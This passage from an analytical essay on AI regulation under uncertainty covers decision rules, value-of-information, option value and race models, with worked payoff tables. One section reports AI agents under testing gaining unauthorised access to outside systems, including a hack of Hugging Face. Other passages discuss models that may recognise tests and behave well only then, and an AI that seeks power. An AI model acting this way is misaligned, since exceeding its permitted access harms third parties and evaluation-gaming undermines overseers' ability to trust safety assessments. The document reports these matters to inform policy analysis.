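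One reply is that when the evidence is as thin as it is for AI, the most reasonable attitude is itself a range, and no single figure within it is the true one. On this view, counting how much of the range supports a policy is more like counting how many members of a committee would vote for it than estimating the probability that the policy is best.

Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, for two reasons. First, writers on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that there is a right answer. Second, most RDM studies count possible futures rather than possible probabilities. Exactly one future will happen, so the reply doesn't apply to those studies.

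Analysts can limit the problem by reporting where a policy fails instead of how often. "Licensing fails when *p* is below 2.25% or above 26.7%" is true however they space the values. Spacing also doesn't affect a finding that a policy passes everywhere, as licensing does with a threshold of 20. In the California study, the 75% coverage figure depends much more on the sampling than does the finding that the state's plan would build too much under one set of conditions and too little under another. Analysts can't avoid weights when no policy passes everywhere and somebody has to say which failures matter more, which is likely to happen often for AI.

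### Why settle for a policy that is good enough?

The second challenge is that robustness doesn't require satisficing. Under Starr's rule, which is also a robust one, a government chooses the policy that is *best* in the most futures. With evenly spaced values of *p*, licensing is best in 62% of the range, the pause in 22%, light measures in 14% and no new rules in 2%. A government could choose licensing on that basis without deciding what was good enough.

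The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, justified it on the grounds that people who search through options one at a time save effort by stopping at the first that meets their needs. This may justify the shortcuts analysts take in building a simulation, but it doesn't justify satisficing at the final stage, when analysts have already worked out how every policy performs and officials can compare the policies side by side.

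Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a different justification, from voting theory. They treat each probability in the range as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, as in most elections. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves of every option that is good enough, and the option with the most approvals wins.

Elections in which people name only one favourite are vulnerable to vote-splitting. In the AI example, suppose officials replaced licensing with three slightly different versions, each the best in a third of the range where licensing used to win. Each version would get about 21% of the votes and the pause would win with 22%, although nothing about the risk or the pause had changed. Approval voting avoids this because a voter who approves of one version will normally approve of the others. This matters for policy because officials can always divide one option into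 several.

However, it works fully only if the standard for approval is fixed. If "good enough" means low regret, the test is menu-dependent, as minimax regret is. For example, adding the "accelerate" policy would make all four original policies fail in the low case. RDM's developers prefer regret because officials want policies that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against vote-splitting matters much more.

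They also argue that regret is the wrong measure for catastrophes. If scientists discovered that runaway warming would make the Earth uninhabitable and that it was too late to stop it, nobody would have any regret in the technical sense, because no available policy could have done better, but it would still be a catastrophe. A government that mainly wants to avoid disaster should therefore set a minimum acceptable outcome.

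In the worked example, this means choosing the lowest payoff society could accept and finding how high *p* could go before each policy's payoff fell below it.

| Lowest acceptable payoff | No new rules | Light measures | Strict licensing | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | passes up to 3% | up to 3.6% | up to 2.5% | nowhere |
| 0 | up to 10% | up to 12.4% | up to 20% | up to 10% |
| −20 | up to 12% | up to 14.9% | up to 25% | everywhere |

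A government that insists on keeping most of the benefits of AI would choose light measures, and one that cares only about avoiding a payoff below −20 would choose the pause. For any minimum between about −13 and 61, licensing meets it over the widest range of *p*. The government doesn't have to estimate *p*, but its choice of a minimum largely determines which policy it picks, much as an estimate would have. This may be an improvement, because voters and politicians have some standing to decide what a society can accept. However, a policy can meet a minimum for expected payoffs and still end in catastrophe.

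Mogensen and Thorstad don't think the case for satisficing is settled. They show that approval voting is better in some ways than letting each voter name a favourite, but other voting systems need no standard of "good enough", and one of them might be better still.

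## When is it worth paying for better evidence before deciding?

The decision rules discussed so far take the range of risk estimates as given. Before choosing, a government could also pay for research that might narrow that range. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. It equals the expected payoff of choosing with that information, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it.

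### What a perfect study would be worth

Suppose a study could reveal which of the three risk cases in the worked example is true. Without the study, a government that gives the cases equal weight would choose licensing, with an expected payoff of 35.9. With the study, it would choose no new rules in the low case (payoff 99), light measures in the middle case (75) and the pause in the high case (−20), for an average payoff of 51.3. The study is therefore worth up to 15.5 units, or about 15% of the value of AI without a catastrophe.

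The regret table gives the same answer more quickly. A perfect study always leads to the best policy for the true case, so its value is the average regret of the policy the government would have chosen without it. Licensing has regrets of 19.4, 7 and 20, which average 15.5.

People who are already fairly sure which case is true gain less from the study.

| | Weight on low, middle and high | Choice without the study | Value of the study |
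|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | one-third each | Strict licensing | 15.5 |
| Optimist | 95%, 4%, 1% | Light measures | 2.0 |
| Pessimist | 1%, 4%, 95% | Long pause | 3.6 |

The optimist expects the study to confirm the low case. That result would let her drop the light measures, which would save only 0.8 units. More than half of the study's value to her comes from the 1% chance that it reveals the high case, where light measures are 121 units worse than the pause. For the pessimist, most of the value comes from the 4% chance that it reveals the middle case, where the pause would waste 68 units.

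Both would pay for a study that cost one unit, even though they expect opposite results and want opposite policies. This makes cheap research easier to agree on than rules. Both would refuse to pay five units, although the study would be worth much more than that to the undecided government. Any harm from waiting for the results also has to be counted when deciding whether a study is worth the money.

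Better evidence has no value when no result would change the choice. Suppose a government is sure that the probability of catastrophe is either 6% or 20%. Licensing has the highest expected value at both figures, so a study showing which is right would be worth nothing to the government, even though one figure is more than three times the other.

A government using a different decision rule would value the same study differently. Under minimax regret, it would pay up to 20 units, because a study that costs *k* leaves it *k* units short of the best policy in every case, while licensing can leave it 20 units short. Under maximin, it would pay nothing, because it would choose the pause in the high case with or without the study, and the study's cost would only make its worst outcome worse.

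### Which events would change people's minds?

Some future events might be good clues to which risk case is true, though no real study can reveal it. From May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tried to find out which events would most change people's forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named warning signs and estimated how much each would change their forecast. Anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions would win $1,000.

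The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of extinction risk, spent about a minute forecasting each one. They then spent longer on a shortlist, and eventually rated 13 of the 75 along with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts worried about extinction also rated some of the questions, but only four to six of them answered each one.

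For each question, forecasters gave the probability of the event and their forecast of extinction if it happened. Let *u* be the current forecast of extinction, *c* the probability of the event, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ the forecasts with and without it. The study measures the change from *u* to a new forecast *q* with a standard quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(q,u) = q\ln\frac{q}{u} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-u}.$$

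This is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as the forecast moves away from *u*. The question's score is the expected divergence, divided by the most that any question could achieve:

$$\frac{c\,D(u_1,u) + (1-c)\,D(u_0,u)}{-u\ln u - (1-u)\ln(1-u)}.$$

McCaslin and colleagues' "percentage of maximum" value of information can be read as the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer to a question is expected to remove. A question that settled for certain whether AI would cause extinction would score 100%.

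One superforecaster, for instance, put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The same forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. The forecaster would raise the extinction estimate a hundredfold, to 10%, if that happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. These numbers give a score of 25%.

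The table shows each group's average score for seven of the events, and the average factor by which each event would multiply a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. "Aligned" AI has goals that match what people intend, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with broadly human-level abilities.

| Event | Superforecasters' score | Factor | Experts' score | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
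| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% | 23 | not asked | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of basic services or rights (by 2030) | 3.55% | 13 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 1.68% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 1.2 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap (by 2030) | 1.37% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 0.8 |
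| Heavy spending on AI, with poor signs for safety (by 2070) | 0.54% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 4.2 |
| No AGI that appears to be aligned (by 2070) | 0.37% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 1.5 |

The ranking is fragile. The superforecaster who scored 25% accounts for most of the 3.55% average for that event, and the other seven average about 0.5%. The top score of 6.34% also depends heavily on one person. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. Forecasters also found the task hard, and many first gave answers that broke the laws of probability.

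The comparison with popular questions gives somewhat stronger evidence. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones scored nine times as high on average, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.025). Among later questions, they scored eleven times as high, but the difference was not significant. The popular questions included ones about AI-made films and language models playing chess, which scored almost zero. Part of the advantage probably comes from selection, since the same eight superforecasters had helped choose the shortlist of new questions. Even so, people who want early warning of a catastrophe should probably write questions for that purpose instead of relying on the ones that attract the most forecasters.

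The two groups seemed to look for different things. The superforecasters, whose average forecast of extinction was 0.25%, responded mainly to actual harm. The experts, who averaged 16.8%, also cared about harm but gave much more weight to whether anyone had aligned advanced AI. If there was still no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts' forecasts would rise and the superforecasters' would fall slightly, perhaps because the superforecasters would take it as a sign that there was no AGI at all.

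The experts also expected to learn little soon. Their average score was 0.6% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070, one of the few statistically significant differences in the study. These results weaken the case for governments to wait a few years before deciding, because the people who are most worried don't expect to learn much in that time.

Several events together could be more informative. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of outcomes for four of the events: the million deaths, the mass exclusion, the power-seeking AI and the pathogens. Their average forecast of extinction, which was 0.94% by then, would rise to about 10% if all four happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. With these figures as the probability in the worked example, the best policy would change from light measures to licensing if all four happened,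 and to no new rules if none did.

A warning event could also make extinction less likely by frightening governments into action. For this reason, the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration said that escalating incidents with many deaths would lower their estimates. Like the catastrophe estimates, these reactions include a guess about what governments will do, which is a drawback for policymakers.

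### Changing a forecast and changing a policy

McCaslin and colleagues measure the value of information by how much an answer would change someone's beliefs, whereas decision theorists usually measure it by how much the answer would improve the person's choice. An answer can change beliefs a lot but improve the choice only a little, or the reverse.

Suppose a government puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, and the answer to a question would move it to either 20% or 5%. The question would score 8%, higher than the superforecasters' average score for any event. But the answer would be worth nothing to the government, because licensing is the best policy in the worked example at all three probabilities. The superforecaster with the score of 25% would gain a little. If the event happened, that person's preferred policy would change from no new rules to licensing, a gain of 40 units. The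 event has a probability of 0.5%, so the expected gain is only 0.2 units.

To measure the second kind of value, researchers would also have to ask people which policies they would support after each answer and how well they expect those policies to work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar step, in which forecasters estimate the cost of different policies and how much each would reduce the risk.

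Another possible aim is to bring the two sides closer together. The *value of discrimination* is the amount by which the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and a worried expert puts it at 20%, a gap of 19 percentage points. The sceptic thinks some warning sign is 10% likely, and would raise their risk estimate to 5.5% if it appeared and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. The expert thinks the sign is 80% likely, and would move to 24% or 4%. Either answer would narrow the gap, to 18.5 points if the sign appeared and 3.5 if it didn't.

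This works only because they disagree about how likely the sign is. Each person's forecast today must equal the average of their forecasts after each possible answer. If both gave the sign the same probability, the average gap afterwards would be at least as large as the gap now. Researchers who want to settle the argument should therefore look for events that one side expects and the other doesn't.

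In the study's first round of ratings, the questions about the mass exclusion by 2030 and the absence of aligned AGI by 2070 had the highest value of discrimination. This is weak evidence because five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators stood in for the worried experts in that round, and their ratings did not match the experts' own views well.

### Have any of the warning signs appeared?

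McCaslin and colleagues suggested surveying the participants again as the questions resolve, starting in 2030, to see whether they change their forecasts as they said they would. Some evidence already suggests that forecasts can move without a formal trigger. Of the seven superforecasters who took part in surveys in both July 2023 and early 2024, one went from 0.1% to 0.4%, another went from 1% to 4.2%, and five didn't change. The researchers couldn't tell whether the two were responding to events or to the exercise of thinking through scenarios.

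Some incidents in 2026 come close to one of the indicators, that developers have to disable or destroy an AI worth more than $5 million after it seeks power. The question's examples of power-seeking include hacking and infiltrating important systems. In July, an OpenAI agent under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

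Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models, while being tested for hacking ability, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

None of these incidents clearly meets the indicator. Slowing development is a milder response than destroying an AI system, and a model that attacks computers it has been told are simulated isn't obviously seeking power. On average, the superforecasters had said that the indicator event would more than double their forecasts, but they would first have to agree that it had happened. Real events will probably settle less than the scores suggest, because they rarely match a question written years earlier.

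Warning signs can also go unnoticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January, turned up only in August, when staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a batch that the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This is reassuring about the rest of the records, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The tests had also caused the incidents they were meant to help prevent. The worked example leaves out this kind of harm from gathering evidence.

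### What is an unreliable test worth?

To see how much accuracy matters, suppose the worked example includes a test that either sounds an alarm or gives the all-clear. An 80% accurate test has an 80% chance of sounding the alarm in the high case and an 80% chance of giving the all-clear in the low or middle case. Its value to the same three people is as follows.

| Accuracy | Undecided | Optimist | Pessimist |
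|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 15.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The undecided government would choose licensing whatever a 70% accurate test showed, so it should pay nothing for one. An 80% accurate test is barely more useful, but a 90% accurate one is worth 6 units. The optimist gets some value even from a poor test, because she is almost indifferent between light measures and no new rules, so a little evidence is enough to change her mind.

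Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm because of misaligned goals was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

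That last doubt matters most for the value of information. Suppose an assessment like this has a 95% chance of reporting a low risk if the low or middle case is true, and an 80% chance even if the high case is true. A report of low risk should then reduce the undecided government's weight on the high case only from 33% to 30%. Licensing remains the best choice until that weight falls to about 11%. A report of low risk would reduce it that far only if the assessment could detect a high risk about three-quarters of the time.

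The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic rests largely on what the models can't do, and that is becoming harder to establish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledges in its own list of limitations that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass even if it were dangerous, which is when the government most needs a warning.

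In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey about how its models were being used inside the company to help argue that the models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report.

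Giving evaluators more access improves the evidence, but only up to a point. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. The following month, METR published two documents based on this access. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A policy with triggers depends on someone being able to tell when a threshold has been crossed, and even with a great deal of private data, the evaluators could say only that it was plausible.

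The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains part of the difficulty. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other companies develop AI faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy if faster development is dangerous. But the public now has METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them, and governments may have to get that evidence some other way.

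### How much evidence should governments demand?

Some people think governments should have solid evidence of a danger before they restrict AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, one of his objections was that regulation should be informed by empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities are developing. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that the state justify limits on freedom supports the same view. The practical argument for waiting is that rules written before anyone understands a danger may target the wrong thing, and companies and officials who have adapted to those rules may then resist changing them.

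Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell dispute this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is essential, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. New or hard-to-measure harms produce less evidence than familiar ones, however serious they are, and AI companies control much of the information about their own systems. Casper and his colleagues also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

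The historical comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be insincere, but not that people who make the demand about AI are insincere, or which side the evidence will eventually support. The argument about who holds the information seems stronger, and Anthropic's redactions illustrate the problem even if the company has a good reason for them.

Casper and his colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They propose 15 goals, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more to pursue these goals.

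In the worked example, the right standard of evidence depends on the quality of the test and the starting estimate of the risk. Suppose the government will introduce licensing only if the test raises an alarm, and will otherwise make no new rules. If the test is 60% accurate, the undecided government's expected payoff from waiting for the result is 18.8, compared with 35.9 from licensing at once. If the test is 90% accurate, the expected payoff from waiting is 37.0, slightly better than licensing at once. These figures assume that the test takes no time.

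The optimist would reach a different conclusion about the weaker test. She expects 88.4 from waiting for an alarm and only 77.9 from licensing at once, so demanding evidence first seems sensible to her even when the test is poor. (She expects still more, 94.9, from ignoring the test and adopting light measures.) A disagreement about how much evidence to require can therefore be a disagreement about the size of the risk.

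Both sides could still support the evidence-gathering measures that Casper and his colleagues want, as long as the measures are cheap and the evidence is good. A government could use a register of AI models to learn who is building them, but it would learn very little about whether they might cause a catastrophe. If the tests that follow are only 80% accurate, their results are worth 0.3 units to the optimist and nothing to the pessimist. At 90% accuracy they are worth 0.4 units to both, so improving the tests may do more to help the two sides agree than collecting more results from existing tests.

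## Does uncertainty favour delaying rules or delaying the technology?

*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, when some alternatives cannot be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in a 1974 paper on preserving wild land, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose a country can flood a valley to build a dam worth 60 units. If it leaves the valley alone, the valley is equally likely to be worth 20 or 90, an average of 55. If the country has to choose today, it should build the dam. But if it can wait until it knows what the valley is worth, it will get 60 half the time and 90 the other half, an average of 75, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than 15. This is true even for a country that doesn't mind risk, because flooding the valley is irreversible. If the country could remove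 the dam and restore the valley for free, it could build now and change its mind later, and waiting would gain it nothing.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds what economists call a *real option*, which is similar to a financial option. The firm gives up that option when it builds, so the factory should earn enough to cover the option's value as well as its own cost.

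### The same argument on both sides

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses real options to argue against passing AI bills. Regulators can act now or keep the option to act later, so he counts the loss of future flexibility against any new rule. He adds that AI isn't unregulated in the meantime, because the US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, as well as consumer protection law and the power to recall products.

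Advocates of a pause make the same argument about the technology. An open letter in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety protocols. If nobody can recall a dangerous system, and researchers will know more about safety in a few years, waiting to build it has option value. Rinehart quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan as saying that the real choice is between adopting now and deferring. Their remark is about investment decisions, so it applies at least as well to deploying AI as to regulating it.

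Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't favour either side. The answer depends on which step is harder to undo and what happens during the wait. Rinehart gives no evidence that AI laws are hard to repeal. He also says that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks, but detection helps only if someone can still act once the danger is visible. But delaying the technology can also do permanent harm, since people could die of a disease that AI would have cured.

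### How long can a government afford to wait?

Suppose the government in the worked example gives the low, middle and high cases equal weight. Instead of choosing licensing now, it could spend 1 unit on readiness, for example by hiring experts and drafting rules it could introduce quickly. Some writers call this kind of approach "radical optionality". The government would introduce no new rules until it learned which case was true, and would then pick the best policy for that case.

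If waiting carried no danger, the government could expect 50.33 units, which is the 51.33 from a free perfect study minus 1 for readiness. The expected payoff of licensing now is 35.87.

But part of the risk falls in the waiting period, when no policy is reducing it. Call this share *s*. In the low case, the government would have made no new rules anyway, so it loses nothing by waiting. In the middle case, light measures would have removed 20% of an expected loss of 30 units, so starting late costs 6*s*. In the high case, the pause would have removed 90% of an expected loss of 300, so starting late costs 270*s*. The average is 92*s*, and waiting is better than licensing now when

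$$50.33 - 92s > 35.87, \quad \text{or} \quad s < 0.157.$$

Waiting therefore wins only if less than about 16% of the total risk falls in the waiting period.

Based on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert medians, about 4% of the catastrophe risk up to 2100 comes before 2030 if AI progress is slow, and about 10% if it is rapid. Half comes before 2050 in both scenarios. These figures are only approximate because they compare medians from separate questions. They suggest that the government could reasonably wait until 2030 but not until 2050.

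Waiting until 2030 probably won't reveal the true case, since even the worried experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study expected to learn little by then. If waiting produces only a 90% accurate test of whether the high case is true, the break-even share falls from 16% to about 6%. With an 80% accurate test, waiting is worse than licensing now however small the share is, because the test's results are worth less than the cost of readiness.

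The break-even share also depends on how likely the government thinks each case is, so option value doesn't settle the dispute between people with different catastrophe estimates. An optimist who gives the low case a 95% chance and the high case 1% would prefer waiting over light measures now if less than a third of the risk fell in the waiting period. A pessimist with those two weights reversed would prefer waiting over an immediate pause only if the share were below about 1%. Under minimax regret, the limit is 7%, because above that, waiting could lose more than 20 units in the high case.

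This comparison also treats licensing as permanent. The government could instead license AI companies now and change the policy once it learns which case is true. Suppose licensing costs 20 units over the whole period, or 2 for a tenth of it, and the risk is spread evenly over time. The table gives the expected payoffs, including the cost of readiness.

| Share of risk in the waiting period | No new rules while waiting | Licensing that the government can repeal | Licensing that it can tighten but not relax |
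|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.7 | 48.0 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 41.1 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| 20% | 31.9 | 41.2 | 34.2 |

If the government can repeal licensing later, it should introduce licensing at once. If it can only tighten licensing, it should wait when the share is 5% or 10%, but not when it is 20%. When the share is 10%, licensing now is better if the chance that it can't be repealed is below about 59%. Rinehart's argument therefore depends on a factual claim about how long rules last.

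### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In the example, the government learns the true case whatever it does in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes a similar assumption in its model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, sectors that have switched will want to switch back, but some of them can't. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. A sector should switch when

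$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where *Q* is the quality of each technology (*N* for new, *O* for old) and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, *μλη* is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck, where *μ* is the belief that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is how soon it would come and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the resulting loss, which depends on the damage *δ*, the discount rate *ρ* and the growth rates *g*.

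Every year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster and assume that, if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a future one is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. They also assume that half the sectors can't switch back to the old technology and that the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best plan reaches full adoption of the new technology in about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, the best plan takes almost 60 years.

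Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's power, and when benefits grow nearly as fast as people discount them, a short delay gives up only a small part of their total value. The formula implies that the first sector should switch after about nine years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one, so the faster technology starts earlier but takes longer to reach the most dangerous sectors. These waits are long partly because the new technology starts out only as good as the old one, so switching early gains little. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right numbers.

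They also find that companies would adopt the technology too fast, because companies bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to ban it in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) reaches a very different answer in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by changing one assumption. He assumes that people discover harms only by using AI. In his two-period model, AI brings a benefit *b* per unit of use and, if it is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to find out whether it is harmful before the second.

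If society can stop using AI after discovering harm, it should adopt AI fully in the first period whenever the probability of harm is below

$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b},$$

where *δ* is now the weight on the second period. Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and *δ* is 0.9. Without any learning, AI would be worth using only if the probability of harm were below 25%. With learning through use, the limit rises to 39%, because a society that tries AI and finds it safe can go on using it.

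If society can't stop using AI, full adoption is best only when the probability is below 15%. Between 15% and about 29%, society should adopt AI partially, and above that not at all. Someone who was mildly optimistic about AI should therefore be more careful than if there were nothing to learn, while someone who was mildly pessimistic should allow a limited trial. (Two of the limits printed in Gans's draft are higher than these, but they don't match its own payoff formulas.)

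Gans's assumption seems right for harms that depend on how people behave. A laboratory test can show that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not what happens to students' motivation when a whole country uses it. The assumption doesn't hold for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply what was learned. Gans says he is mostly concerned with more familiar harms, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

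Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption also has a problem, because time alone may reveal little about a system that nobody has built. If researchers studied weak AI systems for ten years and saw no serious harm, that would be poor evidence that a much stronger system was safe.

### When a rival won't wait

In both models, a single planner decides for everyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. If it is safe, the first country to deploy it gets nearly all the benefits, but if it isn't, both countries suffer the catastrophe.

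Suppose the AI would be worth *V* if safe, costs 10 to deploy and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000. The country that goes first can expect 0.8*V* − 200 − 10, and the other can expect −200. Both payoffs include the expected loss of 200, so it cancels when a country compares them, and going first is better whenever *V* is above 12.5. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only when *V* is above 262.5, and the two countries' combined expected payoff is positive only when *V* is above 512.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region", where countries race even though they expect to lose by it.

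If the catastrophe were twice as bad, going first would still be better whenever *V* was above 12.5, but the leader would need a *V* of 512.5 to expect a gain. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without giving either country a reason to slow down. The incentive to race is stronger if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If a country put the chance of catastrophe at 20% for its own system and 30% for its rival's, it would count an extra 100 units in favour of going first.

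This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep options open by delaying AI in one country. However, Tan compares going first with going second at the same moment, and doesn't compare either with both countries waiting. In his model, waiting would lower the risk for both, because safety research makes AI safer over time. He leaves valuing the option to wait to future work. He finds that the size of a shared catastrophe gives a country no reason to hold back *if its rival is about to deploy anyway*. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from the catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. He says their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

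Tan's remedies change the payoffs. Making the leader post a bond worth twice the cost of the catastrophe would remove the suicide region, but he admits that nobody could afford it. Sharing the prize would also work, though in this example the runner-up would need to receive about 49% of it. Inspections would reassure the countries while both were far from success, but might set off a final sprint when one was close. Races also weaken the case for delaying rules, because a rival's deployment may decide the outcome while a government waits to regulate.

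### What delay costs people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that people alive today also have a great deal to lose by waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without a launch, people live another 40 years on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance of failure, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

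The next model allows waiting while research makes AI safer. If the initial risk is *p*₀ and it falls at a steady rate *r*, the best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the expression in brackets is below 1, it is best to launch immediately.

With the worked example's high estimate of 30% and research that cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about four and a half years, and the launch still carries a 19% risk. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is just over three years and the risk at launch is 3.4%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, launching at once is best because waiting reduces the risk too little. With the middle estimate of 3%, launching at once is best even if research halves the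 risk every year.

The delays are short because so many people die while waiting. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is around 0.75% of the world's population a year. But his model has 2.5% dying each year, because it spreads deaths evenly over time, which means many young people die early. Using 0.75% in the formula raises the best delay in the first case from four and a half years to about 15. That is too long, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, the model seems to considerably overstate how many people would die during a short delay.

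Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after an AI system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

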